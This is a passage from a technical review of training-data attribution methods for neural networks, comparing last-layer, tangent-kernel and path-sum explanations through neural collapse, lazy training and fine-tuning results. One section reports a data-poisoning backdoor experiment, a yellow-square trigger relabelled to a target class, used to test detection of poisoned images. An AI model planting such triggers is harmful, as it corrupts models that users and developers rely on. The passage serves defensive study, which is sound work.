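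For explanations, the gathering of the features matters most. If it is complete, φ(xᵢ) = μ_c for every training example in class c, and the sum over examples becomes

Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x) = Σ_c A_c μ_c·φ(x)

where A_c is the sum of the example weights in class c. A sum over 50,000 photographs has turned into a sum over ten class means. Every example in a class has the same kernel value, μ_c·φ(x), so only the weights αᵢ can rank one above another. The test input affects how the classes compare, and the examples of the predicted class usually come first because they have positive weights and the largest kernel values.

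Under complete collapse, examples of the same class have identical features and targets, so even their weights are equal and the examples all tie. They can be ranked only when collapse is incomplete, using the variation that remains.

Softmax magnifies this variation in the weights. Suppose a network classifies photographs as antelope or deer, and its antelope logit exceeds its deer logit by 2.3 times the first feature minus 2.3 times the second. Two training photographs of antelopes have the features (2, 0) and (2.3, 0). Their logits differ by 4.6 and 5.29, which gives antelope probabilities of 0.990 and 0.995. The first photograph has twice the remaining error and so twice the weight. For any test photograph whose first feature is positive, the kernel value is only 1.15 times as large for the second training photograph as for the first, so the first still contributes 1.7 times as much.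 This would explain why Sui and colleagues found the same top three training photographs for several test photographs of one class.

The argument requires only the training features to collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms collapse on training data but reports that it did not occur on test data for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The features of a test photograph may therefore lie well away from their class mean, which can change the balance between the classes. But if the features of a class's training photographs coincide, the order of those photographs is the same for every test photograph.

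### When do features collapse?

Recent experiments found that the degree of collapse depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained small networks with cross-entropy and the Adam optimiser. The networks classified all training images correctly from the tenth pass through the data, but throughout 600 passes the variance within classes stayed above 7.6 percent of the variance between class means. At that level, an example's typical distance from its class mean is 28 percent of the class mean's typical distance from the centre, which leaves some room for similarities between individual examples. Rupa got the variance ratio below 1 percent by switching to a squared-error loss after 200 passes.

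Rupa also trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping or flipping training images, as did Papyan and colleagues. According to Rupa, augmentation increases variation within classes. Many networks used in practice may therefore collapse less than those in the experiments.

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared six optimisers in about 3,900 training runs. Collapse required weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's gradient, the method of shrinking also mattered. Networks trained with Adam, which adds the gradient of a squared penalty to the loss gradient before rescaling, often collapsed. Networks trained with AdamW, which shrinks the parameters in a separate step, did not fully collapse.

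This is less reassuring for last-layer explanations than it sounds. In the best AdamW run, variation within classes measured 0.01, as low as for any other optimiser. The main failure was in the alignment between the class means and the rows of W, and the ranking argument does not need that alignment.

Training with a squared penalty from the start makes the sum over examples exact, but it also encourages the collapse that makes examples of the same class hard to tell apart.

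In representer point selection, an example's softmax weights add up to zero over the classes, because its target and its predicted probabilities both add up to 1. If W is a weighted sum with these weights, its rows must therefore add up to the zero vector. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the sum of the rows was from zero in a small ResNet trained on pictures of clothing, and found a value of 0.0002 with ordinary gradient descent and 5.3 with AdamW. The AdamW layer therefore cannot equal the representer sum, and a user would have to refit it. Adding up the rows of W quickly detects such cases, but a last layer can pass this test without being stationary.

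Large classification problems retain more structure. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, followed ImageNet photographs through ResNet152. The photographs formed a single group at layer 34, animals had separated from objects at layer 97, and groups for individual classes appeared only around layer 140. Related classes still clustered together in the logits, which would not happen if all class means were equally far apart.

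Language models lack several of the usual conditions for collapse. They predict the next word or word fragment, so they have more classes than features, and developers usually train them for only a few passes over the data. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) nevertheless found, in 230 models trained on short stories, that the properties of collapse developed with larger models and stronger regularisation.

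### How well does each kernel reproduce the network?

In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested what the other layers add by building surrogates of the same network with different kernels. They fitted each surrogate's example weights, and an offset for each class, to the training labels. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the surrogate's probability for the correct class with the network's across the test inputs. Kendall's correlation is the share of input pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

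Their main kernel sums the tangent kernel's entries that pair a class with itself and divides by the lengths of the gradients, so an input always has a similarity of 1 with itself. The table shows results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and for BERT, a language network trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The last two columns show how often the surrogate and the network give an input the same wrong class.

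| Kernel | Rank correlation, ResNet18 | Rank correlation, BERT | Shared errors, ResNet18 | Shared errors, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel, normalised | 0.776 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Tangent kernel, not normalised | 0.658 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Features from several layers | 0.768 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer kernel | 0.630 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.776 means the two models order 89 percent of pairs the same way, compared with 82 percent for 0.630. The surrogates' test accuracies were all within one percentage point of the network's, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

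The normalised tangent kernel clearly does best on rank correlation, but the extra layers may not be the main reason. Without normalisation, it barely beats the last-layer kernel on ResNet18 and does not beat it on BERT. The kernel that sums features from several layers provides better evidence that the earlier layers help, because it beats the last-layer kernel on both networks without using gradients. On BERT, however, the last-layer surrogate reproduced the network's errors more often than any other surrogate.

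The last-layer kernel's correlation of 0.630 is also surprisingly low, because with 50,000 training images, some set of example weights should reproduce the network's logits exactly. The score therefore reflects a surrogate refitted to the labels, and this surrogate can weigh the small remaining differences within a class quite differently from the original last layer. Yeh and colleagues refit to the network's own outputs, so the figure does not directly apply to their method.

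### Tracing poisoned images

Engel and colleagues also tested whether each kernel could trace a manipulated prediction back to manipulated training data. They placed a yellow square in a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabeled these images as one target class, and trained a 21-layer network. Adding the square to a test image then made the network predict the target class. For each test image, with and without the square, they used each kernel to find the five most similar training images. If at least three of the five contained the square, they flagged the test image as poisoned.

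The tangent kernels and the kernel with features from several layers had precision and recall above 99 percent. Precision is the share of flagged images that contain the square, and recall is the share of images with the square that the method flags. The last-layer kernel had a precision of 1.65 percent and a recall of 50.6 percent.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. There were as many test images with the square as without it, so a method that flags half of the poisoned images has a precision of at least 34 percent, even if it also flags every clean one. The figures would make sense if they had been swapped, but the kernel would still have failed, because it would have found fewer than 2 percent of the poisoned images.

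Engel and colleagues suspect that neural collapse makes the last-layer kernel less sensitive to differences within a class, which could explain the failure here. A ship with a yellow square and an ordinary image of the target class have the same label, so training draws their features together. The last layer only needs to represent the target class and can lose the reason an image belongs there. The square is still easy to find in earlier layers, even without gradients.

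Poor fitting of the surrogate may also have contributed. On the test images with the square, the last-layer surrogate's accuracy was 81 percentage points below the network's. But the network's own last layer uses the same features and does respond to the square, so the features contain enough information to assign these images to the target class. Last-layer features also sometimes preserve the mark. DualDA, which uses the same kernel, found marked training images perfectly in a similar test on animal photographs.

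### A few examples or the whole class?

In every case that Engel and colleagues plotted with their normalised tangent kernel, the mean contribution of a class lay within the middle half of its distribution, and no small group of training images dominated. A user who sees the five images with the largest contributions may therefore wrongly assume that they account for most of the prediction. For example, if 5,000 images contribute 0.002 each, they add 10 to the logit, while an image that contributes ten times as much adds only 0.02.

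They conclude that showing only the top images can mislead. However, they attribute the even spread partly to normalisation, which limits how much an image with long gradients can contribute. The spread also depends on the surrogate, since DualDA's sums include only the support vectors. For the last-layer kernel, collapse should make the spread more even, because nearly identical features make the contributions within a class nearly equal. Showing the top images together with the total for each class and the top images' share of it would therefore be more informative.

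### Contributions that cancel

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, a paper on text classifiers, offers the cancellation effect as another explanation for weak results from the last layer. If one training example raises a parameter by 5 and another lowers it by 4.9, the parameter moves by only 0.1, yet both examples receive large scores through it. The cancellation ratio divides the total size of the changes, 9.9, by the net movement, 0.1, which gives 99.

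Yeh and co-authors expected more cancellation in later layers, because different texts share more of the processing there. They tested this on a small convolutional network that sorted news articles by topic. From the first layer to the last, the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two articles rose from 0.035 to 0.23, and the cancellation ratio rose from 1,863 to 2,966. They then ranked training articles with TracIn, removed the ones that most supported a prediction, and retrained the network. The prediction for the correct class fell by an average of 0.077 when the ranking used the first layer and 0.016 when it used the last.

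In a text classifier, the first layer is usually the word embedding, a table with one vector for each word. A text's gradient in this table is zero for every word the text does not contain, so comparing two texts means summing over the words they share. The sum still reflects context, because each gradient passes back through all the later layers. For instance, the word "not" had a gradient similarity of 0.34 between two sentence pairs that both used it as a negation, but −0.05 between one of those pairs and a pair with the phrase "not only". Texts that share no words can still be compared through the markers that open and close every input.

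The main experiments used BERT and removed 10 to 100 of the 50,000 training texts for each test text. The table gives the average change in the prediction for the correct class.

| Method | Toxic comments: supporters removed | Toxic comments: opponents removed | News: supporters removed | News: opponents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer point selection | −0.008 | 0.021 | −0.016 | 0.028 |
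| Influence functions, last layer | −0.008 | 0.014 | −0.018 | 0.033 |
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 | 0.023 | −0.021 | 0.028 |
| Word overlap times loss gradients | −0.067 | 0.063 | −0.090 | 0.072 |
| TracIn, word embeddings | −0.100 | 0.149 | −0.166 | 0.130 |

The three last-layer methods use different formulas but did about equally badly, which suggests that the layer is the problem. Even a crude measure of word overlap, weighted toward rare words, beat them on both tasks. The overlap measure did not help on a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where a single "not" can reverse the answer. The word embeddings still did well there. Removing the supporters they identified lowered the prediction by 0.198, while removing those identified by last-layer TracIn raised it slightly.

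The advantage of word embeddings was smaller for RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. Removing opponents chosen with word embeddings raised the toxicity predictions by 0.033, compared with 0.023 for opponents chosen with last-layer influence functions. The advantage also shrank when the candidates were the 5,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with the test comment, so shared words account for a good part of it. The paper limits its claim to networks in which all layers are trained for classification.

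These experiments support using earlier layers, but do not show that cancellation causes the difference. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested the cancellation explanation on four larger language models. They added wrong labels to eight text datasets, computed influence scores from different groups of layers, removed the 30 percent of examples with the worst scores, and retrained. The cancellation ratio had little or no correlation with the resulting accuracy. They also constructed a case in which adding a parameter with extreme cancellation makes a wrongly labelled example easier to separate from a correct one. The most useful influence scores often came from early or middle attention layers, which combine information from different words. With ordinary averaging, the last layer was generally among the worst.

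Yeh and co-authors used the scores to try to change individual predictions, while Vitel and Chhabra used them to look for examples that harm overall accuracy. A layer could be useful for one purpose and poor for the other, but both sets of results are evidence against choosing the last layer by default.

### Memorisation in the earlier layers

Some training examples affect a network mainly by changing its features. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, showed this by measuring memorisation. They defined it as the probability that a network classifies an example correctly after training on it, minus the same probability after training without it. A score near 1 means the rest of the data does not predict the label, as with unusual or mislabelled images.

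Retraining many times without each example would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 ResNet50 networks, each on a random 70 percent of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For each training image, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it. Comparing the two groups on a test image measures the training image's influence on that test image.

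As a shortcut, they then trained one ResNet50 on all the images, kept its features fixed, and trained only a new last layer on each random subset. This was 720 times faster, but it missed nearly all the memorisation. Only 38 of the 50,000 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full training. The layer had more than 200,000 parameters, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the difference.

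The test accuracies point to the cause. A new last layer trained on 70 percent of the images reached 75.8 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for the network trained on all of them. Full networks trained on 70 percent of the images reached only 72.3 percent. The images left out of the last layer's training had already improved the features, so leaving them out at that stage barely lowered accuracy.

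This also affects how a memorised image appears in a last-layer explanation. Feldman and Zhang found that the features of memorised images lie close to those of other images with the same label. For example, a strange photograph of a bee may have the features of a typical bee because the earlier layers learned to treat it as one. The last layer then classifies it with little error, so its weight in the explanation is small. A test photograph that looks just like it may also have similar kernel values with hundreds of other bee photographs. As a result, no single term in the sum reflects how much the strange photograph changed the network, even though the change may have been large.

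The shortcut also made the influence scores worse. It still found 457 pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.15, but most of these pairs did not look alike. With full training, most high-influence pairs looked alike, and the pairs with the highest scores were almost always near duplicates or photographs taken together.

### The case for the last layer

Including more layers can also make a score worse. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) used influence functions to find training examples that are vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that works out whether an example was in the training set. For one CIFAR-10 network, computing the scores took more than two hours with all layers and 30 seconds with only the last. The last-layer scores also identified the vulnerable examples better. Influence functions are fragile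 in deep networks, and restricting them to the last layer may remove more error than useful information.

This doesn't contradict Feldman and Zhang's result. They measured how much an example changes predictions, and the last-layer estimates were far too low. Scores can be far too small for every example and still rank the most vulnerable ones near the top. Finding those examples requires only a ranking of the training set, whereas an explanation has to connect particular training examples to a particular prediction.

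Retraining the last layer is also more predictable than retraining the whole network. Once the features are fixed, the penalised fit has a single solution, while the result of retraining a whole network can depend on its random starting point. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment, test accuracy varied by 0.1 percentage points between retrained last layers and by 0.3 points between full networks.

The last-layer kernel's speed advantage has shrunk, however. Engel and colleagues needed 389 hours to compute the full tangent kernel for ResNet18, but only 1.1 hours after compressing the gradients by random projection. For BERT, the time fell from 1,200 hours to 22 minutes. The compressed kernels' rank correlations with the networks were still 0.737 for ResNet18 and 0.80 for BERT, well above those of the last-layer kernel. A user with an hour of computing time therefore no longer has to choose the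 last layer for speed alone.

How a user combines the scores can matter as much as the choice of layer. Vitel and Chhabra replaced averaging with a vote. They ranked the training examples separately for each validation example and gave the most votes to those scored as most harmful, which prevents a few very large scores from dominating the result. With this change, TracIn applied to the last layer rose from twelfth place to a tie for first on the language model Mistral 7B, and from tenth to second on RoBERTa. The last layer evidently did contain useful information about the wrong labels, but averaging had hidden it.

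## Do a network's features stay fixed during training?

A last-layer explanation takes the finished network's features as given. It would miss none of the training examples' influence if the features had not changed during training, because the examples could then have affected the network only through its last layer. In a well-known theory of very wide networks, the tangent kernel stays constant during training, but the features can change even when the kernel does not. In networks trained from scratch in the usual way, both change.

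### Linearisation and lazy training

Let θ₀ be the network's parameters before training. For parameters θ close to θ₀,

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where f₀(x) is the untrained network's output and ∇f₀(x) its gradient. The right side is a linear model whose features, the gradients, stay fixed at θ₀. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, point out that the network and this linear model always train alike at first. They call training lazy if the two stay close until the end.

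Lazy training would yield a sum over examples without any penalty or stationary point. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, added up over the examples, and training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The parameters then move at the rate Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))∇f(xᵢ). By the chain rule, the output at x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(xᵢ, x)

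where K is the tangent kernel at that moment. If K never changes, adding up these rates over time gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x)

Each αᵢ is a tracked weight like those of Tsai and colleagues, here example i's error accumulated over the whole of training.

### What stays constant in a very wide network

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that K stays fixed during training in the limit where the number of units in every hidden layer goes to infinity. In that limit, the kernel of an untrained network doesn't depend on its particular random parameters, only on its depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of the initial parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual structure of such proofs as a bootstrap. One assumes that the kernel is stable, shows that the parameters then move only a little, and uses this small movement, together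 with the width, to justify the assumption.

Whether features stay fixed depends on how the network scales its sums as well as on its width. Jacot and colleagues divide the sum over a layer's n units by √n. Take a hidden layer of 10,000 units with output weights of 1 or −1, and suppose training has to raise the output by 1. With division by √n, which is 100, each unit only has to shift by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output. With division by n, each unit has to shift by 1. Widening the network makes the first shift even smaller but leaves the second just as large. Chizat and colleagues prove more generally that, for networks with one hidden layer, multiplying the sum over m units by 1/√m leads to lazy training as m grows, while multiplying by 1/m does not.

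They also show that width is only one way to make training lazy. Multiplying the output of almost any model by a large number α has the same effect, provided that the output starts near zero, because a tiny change in the parameters is then enough for the output to reach the labels. The parameters move by an amount proportional to 1/α. Larger initial weights also make training lazy in many networks, again provided that the initial output doesn't grow with them.

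The example with 10,000 units shows that the phrase "fixed features" can mislead. No unit moves by more than 0.01, so the similarities between inputs hardly change. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) accordingly describes the hidden layer of a one-hidden-layer network as random and fixed in the infinite-width limit. Yet in the example the small shifts together produce the entire change in the output. Jacot and colleagues also observe that the movement of single units vanishes as width grows, but that their collective movement remains significant and is how the lower layers learn. Holding the features exactly at their initial values would remove this part of the learning.

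### The same function from two starting points

A network with three parameters makes the difference easier to see. Let

f(x) = u(v·x)

where u is a number and v = (v₁, v₂). The last layer is u, and each input has the single feature v·x. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1, so their features are v₁ and v₂. The gradient is v·x with respect to u and ux with respect to v, which gives the tangent kernel

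K(x, x') = (v·x)(v·x') + u² x·x'

The first term is the last-layer kernel. The second comes from the feature extractor.

Under gradient flow, u² and v₁² + v₂² grow at the same rate, so their difference never changes. Training ends when both outputs equal 1, which requires v₁ = v₂ = 1/u. These two facts determine the final weights.

| | Small start | Its end | Large start | Its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
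| Last layer u | 0.014 | 1.19 | 10 | 10.001 |
| Feature of (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Feature of (0, 1) | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tangent kernel of (0, 1) with itself | 0.0003 | 2.12 | 100 | 100.03 |
| Tangent kernel between the two inputs | −0.0001 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.01 |

With the small initialization, the network learns features during training. The features of the two inputs start with opposite signs and end up the same. The tangent kernel grows several thousandfold, and its value for the pair of inputs changes sign.

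The large start is a clear case of lazy training. The parameter vector starts with length 10 and moves by 0.14, and the tangent kernel of (0, 1) with itself rises by 0.03 percent. The linearised network would end with features of 0.1 and u = 10, almost exactly where the real one ends. Chizat and colleagues test for lazy training by multiplying the initial error by the curvature of the outputs in the parameters, then dividing by the squared size of the outputs' gradient. A result far below 1 guarantees lazy training. It is about 0.014 for the large start and about 3,600 for the small start.

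Even so, the features at the large start went from 0 to 0.1, and the network could not have fitted the labels without that change. While both features were zero, the output was zero for any value of u, so training the last layer alone would have failed. A constant tangent kernel therefore implies only that the gradients barely changed, not that the last-layer features were fixed. Here the gradients depend mostly on u, which didn't have to change.

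The kind of training can't be inferred from the finished function, because both networks compute f(x) = x₁ + x₂ for every input. Their last-layer features are also proportional to each other, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are identical under the last-layer kernel in both networks. Only the tangent kernel distinguishes the networks. At the end of the lazy run, its value is 0.01 between the two training inputs and 100.03 between each input and itself, so the two inputs are almost unrelated under this kernel.

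### Is ordinary training lazy?

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the assumptions of neural tangent kernel theory: infinitely wide layers, special scaling factors, an infinitesimal learning rate, unlimited training time and parameters that stay near their initial values. Practical networks violate several of these, which raises the question of how much the violations matter.

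Chizat and colleagues forced standard image networks into the lazy regime, where features stay nearly fixed during training. They subtracted each network's initial output from its current output, multiplied the difference by up to 10 million, and trained on CIFAR-10. To confirm that the networks had become effectively linear, they checked that the ReLU units were active for the same images before and after training. A widened ResNet reached 91.0 percent test accuracy with normal training and 56.7 percent when linearised. For a widened VGG-11, the figures were 89.7 and 61.7 percent.

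Poor optimisation explains part of the gap. The linearised networks had far more parameters than training images, yet they classified only 55 and 61 percent of those images correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a linear problem that gradient descent solves very slowly. They cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4 percent and a random-features method that reached 84.2 percent, so methods with fixed features can do better than 56.7 percent. Still, the experiment shows that the standard networks were not training lazily, because making them do so changed the result so much.

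In a smaller experiment, Chizat and colleagues generated labels from a network with three hidden units and trained a larger network on them. When the larger network started with small weights, its units turned towards the directions of the three units that had generated the labels. Training was lazy when the initial weights were large, and the units hardly moved. The network still fitted the training data, but it did worse on new inputs.

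### When the kernel moves

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the tangent kernel as ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At each point they computed the matrix of kernel values between training images, and they compared these matrices by cosine similarity. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three passes through the data. It then kept changing at a slower, steady rate, even when the learning rate stayed constant.

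To find out when the kernel becomes useful, they trained the network normally for a while, then linearised it and continued training the linear model. Linearising at the very start gave the classical fixed-kernel model. Waiting for three or four passes through the data cut the error by at least two thirds. When they waited for 30 to 90 of the 200 passes, the linear model did about as well as a network trained normally to the end. This explains why tangent kernels from halfway through training or later scored so much better than initial ones in Tsai and colleagues' removal tests.

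Large learning rates only partly explain the early departure from the theory. Fort and colleagues repeated the comparison with a very low learning rate, and the real network still outperformed its linearised version if they made the switch during the first few passes. The difference disappeared when they switched later.

Chance also has the most influence early in training. Fort and colleagues copied a network at different points in training and trained the copies on differently ordered batches. Copies made during the first passes through the data ended with clearly different kernels, while those made later ended with more similar ones. So the features that an explanation takes as given may depend on the order of the first training images as well as on the images themselves.

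### Features learned before the loss falls

If a network's tangent kernel changes mostly before the network has learned to predict anything, the final kernel might still account for nearly all of the output. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) identifies conditions under which this happens and calls the effect silent alignment. The kernel aligns with the directions that matter for the task while it is still small, then grows only in scale as the loss falls.

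In the two-input network with the small start, the cosine similarity between the two inputs' gradients nearly reaches its final value while the outputs are still small. By time 2, the similarity has risen from −0.34 to 0.32, close to its final value of 0.33, and both features are positive, at about 0.09 and 0.07. But the outputs are only about 0.01, and the loss has fallen by 2 percent. The outputs do not reach one half until about time 3.6.

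Atanasov and colleagues observed the same order of events in a ReLU network trained on 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel aligned with the labels around time 50, and the loss began to fall around time 300. Kernel regression reproduced the trained network's predictions well with the final tangent kernel but not with the initial one. For a wide ResNet trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the final kernel's predictions also agreed strongly with the network's.

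In such a network, the output is again a sum over training examples with one weight each, even though the network's features changed. But the frozen-feature assumption is still false, because the kernel in the sum was learned from the training data.

The initial weights must be small and the inputs must be whitened, meaning transformed to vary equally in all directions. Ordinary photographs are far from whitened, because a few directions, such as overall brightness, account for much of their variation. Atanasov and colleagues found that without whitening, the kernel keeps changing direction while the loss falls, and the trained network departs from the predictions of its final kernel.

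### Do features settle?

Two measurements from 2026 suggest that most of the change comes early in other networks too. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the tangent kernel of a vision transformer on ten training points. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 of 800 passes, and its plotted values looked the same from pass 219 onward. But ten points are very few, and slow changes of the kind Fort and colleagues measured may not be visible in the plots.

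*Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (2026) used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare an encoder's features at different points in training on CIFAR-10. CKA measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and equals 1 if the arrangements differ only by rotation and overall scale. After 50,000 steps, the similarity to the starting features had dropped to 0.46. From step 30,000 on, neighbouring checkpoints had a similarity above 0.95.

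Features may still be changing even when neighbouring checkpoints are highly similar. CKA is a kind of cosine, and a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Five such changes in the same direction would add up to about 90 degrees, which means no similarity. Features are also likely to keep changing slowly late in training, because that is when neural collapse develops.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

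Many networks today are fine-tuned from a pretrained one, and how much their features change depends on the layer and the task. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) cites work by Merchant and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning BERT on a task mainly changes the top layers and leaves the lower ones stable. *SliceFine* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on two paraphrase tasks left even the final layer's features close to the pretrained ones. Fine-tuning to judge film reviews or grammaticality changed the upper layers more, especially when the method could alter more of each weight matrix.

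This is a problem for last-layer explanations, because the features they use come from the part of the network that changes most. The gorilla study by Nolting and colleagues shows the same pattern in images. They fitted linear probes for an animal's sex to DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, and to a version fine-tuned to recognise individual gorillas. The two probes pointed in nearly the same direction in the first layer (cosine similarity of about 0.95), but not in the last (about 0.25).

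This low figure somewhat exaggerates the difference, because fine-tuning could have rotated the feature space without changing what it represents. Nolting and colleagues therefore also applied each probe to the other network's features. The probes transferred well through most layers but less well near the output. The two networks separated the sexes about equally well, so fine-tuning had mostly rearranged information that the pretrained network already contained.

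The evidence for large language models seems at first to conflict. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the tangent kernel while fine-tuning two models with about 8 billion parameters on financial texts. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains small additions to them. The kernel changed in size, but its cosine similarity with the initial kernel stayed above 0.99 in some measurements. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing directions.

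A similarity of 0.99 still allows changes that matter to an explanation. Suppose two inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves, and the value between them falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The cosine similarity between the old and new kernel matrices is still 0.998, because the large values common to both dominate it. An explanation depends on exactly those differences between kernel values. Wang and colleagues also prove that when the kernel is this stable, training follows the initial kernel up to a perturbation. At a similarity of 0.99, their bound on the perturbation is about 14 percent of the initial kernel's size, times the size of the loss gradient.

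In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) trained a 48-layer language model on seven tasks in succession and measured how its hidden representations changed on mathematics and code that were not part of any task. When Wu trained one LoRA adapter throughout, the representations changed by 97 percent of their original size on mathematics and 39 percent on code. When he trained a new adapter for each task and merged it into the network afterwards, the changes were 64 and 35 percent. In both cases, the changes kept growing from task to task. If the lengths of the vectors had stayed the same, a change of 97 percent would mean a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the original. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a single random seed.

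The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities, models, tasks and amounts of training. In the two-input network with a large initialization, the tangent kernel kept a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 with its initial value while the features grew from zero. A stable tangent kernel can justify using the initial gradients to predict the course of fine-tuning, as Wang and colleagues do to select training data, but it doesn't justify treating the last layer's features as fixed.

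Wu's experiment also reverses the usual assumption that the features stay fixed while the output layer learns. He kept the output layer frozen, so the fine-tuning examples changed the logits only by changing the features. A last-layer sum fitted to the finished model could still divide its logits among those examples, but it would wrongly attribute their influence to changes in the last layer's weights.

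Even updates confined to a small part of a network can change its features. In a third version, Wu trained only a table near the model's input that stores vectors for short word sequences. The representations of mathematics and code still changed by 26 and 15 percent, respectively, although these changes did not grow after the first task. How much the model forgot of an earlier task depended on how much the representations of that task's inputs had changed, while changes on general inputs predicted forgetting poorly. To justify treating features as fixed for a particular prediction, one would therefore have to measure them on similar inputs.

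A developer can enforce lazy fine-tuning by penalising distance from the pretrained parameters, as *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) does. Earlier work only assumed that a fine-tuned model would stay close enough to those parameters for a linear approximation. The penalty makes the approximation more reliable, but it also changes the training and possibly the resulting model.

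### Features that are fixed by construction

The simplest way to keep features fixed is to freeze all the layers of a pretrained network and fit a linear classifier to the features of some labelled examples. This is common when labelled data are scarce. If the classifier is trained to a stationary point with a squared penalty on its weights, the sum over the labelled examples describes the classifier in use, without a refitted copy. The frozen-feature assumption also holds for these examples, as long as they played no part in the pretraining.

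Random features are the extreme case of fixed features. *From Approximation to Emergence* considers a network whose hidden layer keeps its random initial weights while training changes only the output layer. The network therefore learns from data only in the layer that the representer sum covers.

Linear probes are also classifiers on frozen features, though people fit them to find out what a network represents. In the gorilla study, a probe for sex reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 on animals excluded from both the probe's training and the fine-tuning. AUROC here is the probability that the probe gives a random photograph of a male a higher score for "male" than a random photograph of a female.

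Besides splitting the probe's output among its training images, Nolting and colleagues removed the images of one gorilla at a time and refitted the probe. The AUROC on new animals never changed by more than 0.016, and they conclude that the network encodes sex redundantly across the population. Refitting measures exactly how removing a gorilla affects the probe. But the same gorillas had been used to fine-tune the network, which was not retrained, so a removed gorilla still influenced the features. The result shows that the probe does not depend on any single animal, but not whether the features do. Refitting the probe on the original DINOv3, which had not been fine-tuned on these animals, would come much closer to a full removal.

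The distinction matters because Nolting and colleagues show that the network uses the direction the probe found. They shifted the activations of gorilla photographs in a middle layer along this direction, towards the opposite sex. In 24 percent of cases, the most similar other gorilla according to the network changed to one of the opposite sex, compared with less than 4 percent for random directions. The contributions measure how each image influenced the probe, so they don't show which images led the network to distinguish the sexes. Fine-tuning never used labels for sex, and DINOv3 already separated the sexes about as well before fine-tuning.

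In every such case, the data that produced the features get no credit. In the two-input network, training from the small start ends with a feature of 0.84 for both inputs. If we freeze these features and fit a new last layer to (1, 0) alone, without a penalty, the new network outputs 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Because (1, 0) is the new layer's only training example, the sum credits it with the entire output at (0, 1). But the feature of (0, 1) is v₂, and only the earlier training on (0, 1) could have raised it from −0.01 to 0.84.

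Nolting and colleagues found something similar on a realistic scale. They fitted a probe to just 46 photographs, one per gorilla, and it still separated the sexes well in the middle and later layers. A representer sum would divide the probe's entire output among those 46 images. It would leave out the images from which DINOv3 learned to recognise bodies and faces, although 46 photographs could hardly have been enough without them.

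## Is there an exact sum over examples when the features change?

A last-layer sum omits the examples' effect on the features. One can include this effect by following the training run. Each step changes the network's output a little, and that change can be divided among the examples used in the step. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives a path sum. It can be exact even if the features change completely, but it depends on the particular run, and its terms are usually not a fixed weight times a fixed kernel.

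### Adding up the steps

Let L'ᵢ be the derivative of example i's loss in the network's output at that example. The gradient-flow formula for squared error carries over to any differentiable loss: the output at any input x changes at the rate −Σᵢ L'ᵢK(xᵢ, x), where K is the current tangent kernel. Integrating from the start of training to its end at time T gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ L'ᵢ(t) Kₜ(xᵢ, x) dt

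where f₀(x) is the output before training. Each integral, with its minus sign, is example i's share of the output. The derivation needs no penalty, no stationary point and no particular width. Unless training is lazy, the loss derivative and the kernel change together, so one generally cannot take the kernel out of the integral.

The two-input network f(x) = u(v·x), trained on (1, 0) and (0, 1) with label 1 for both, shows what the path sum adds. The table breaks down the network's output of 1 at the test input (0, 1).

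| | Share of (1, 0) | Share of (0, 1) |
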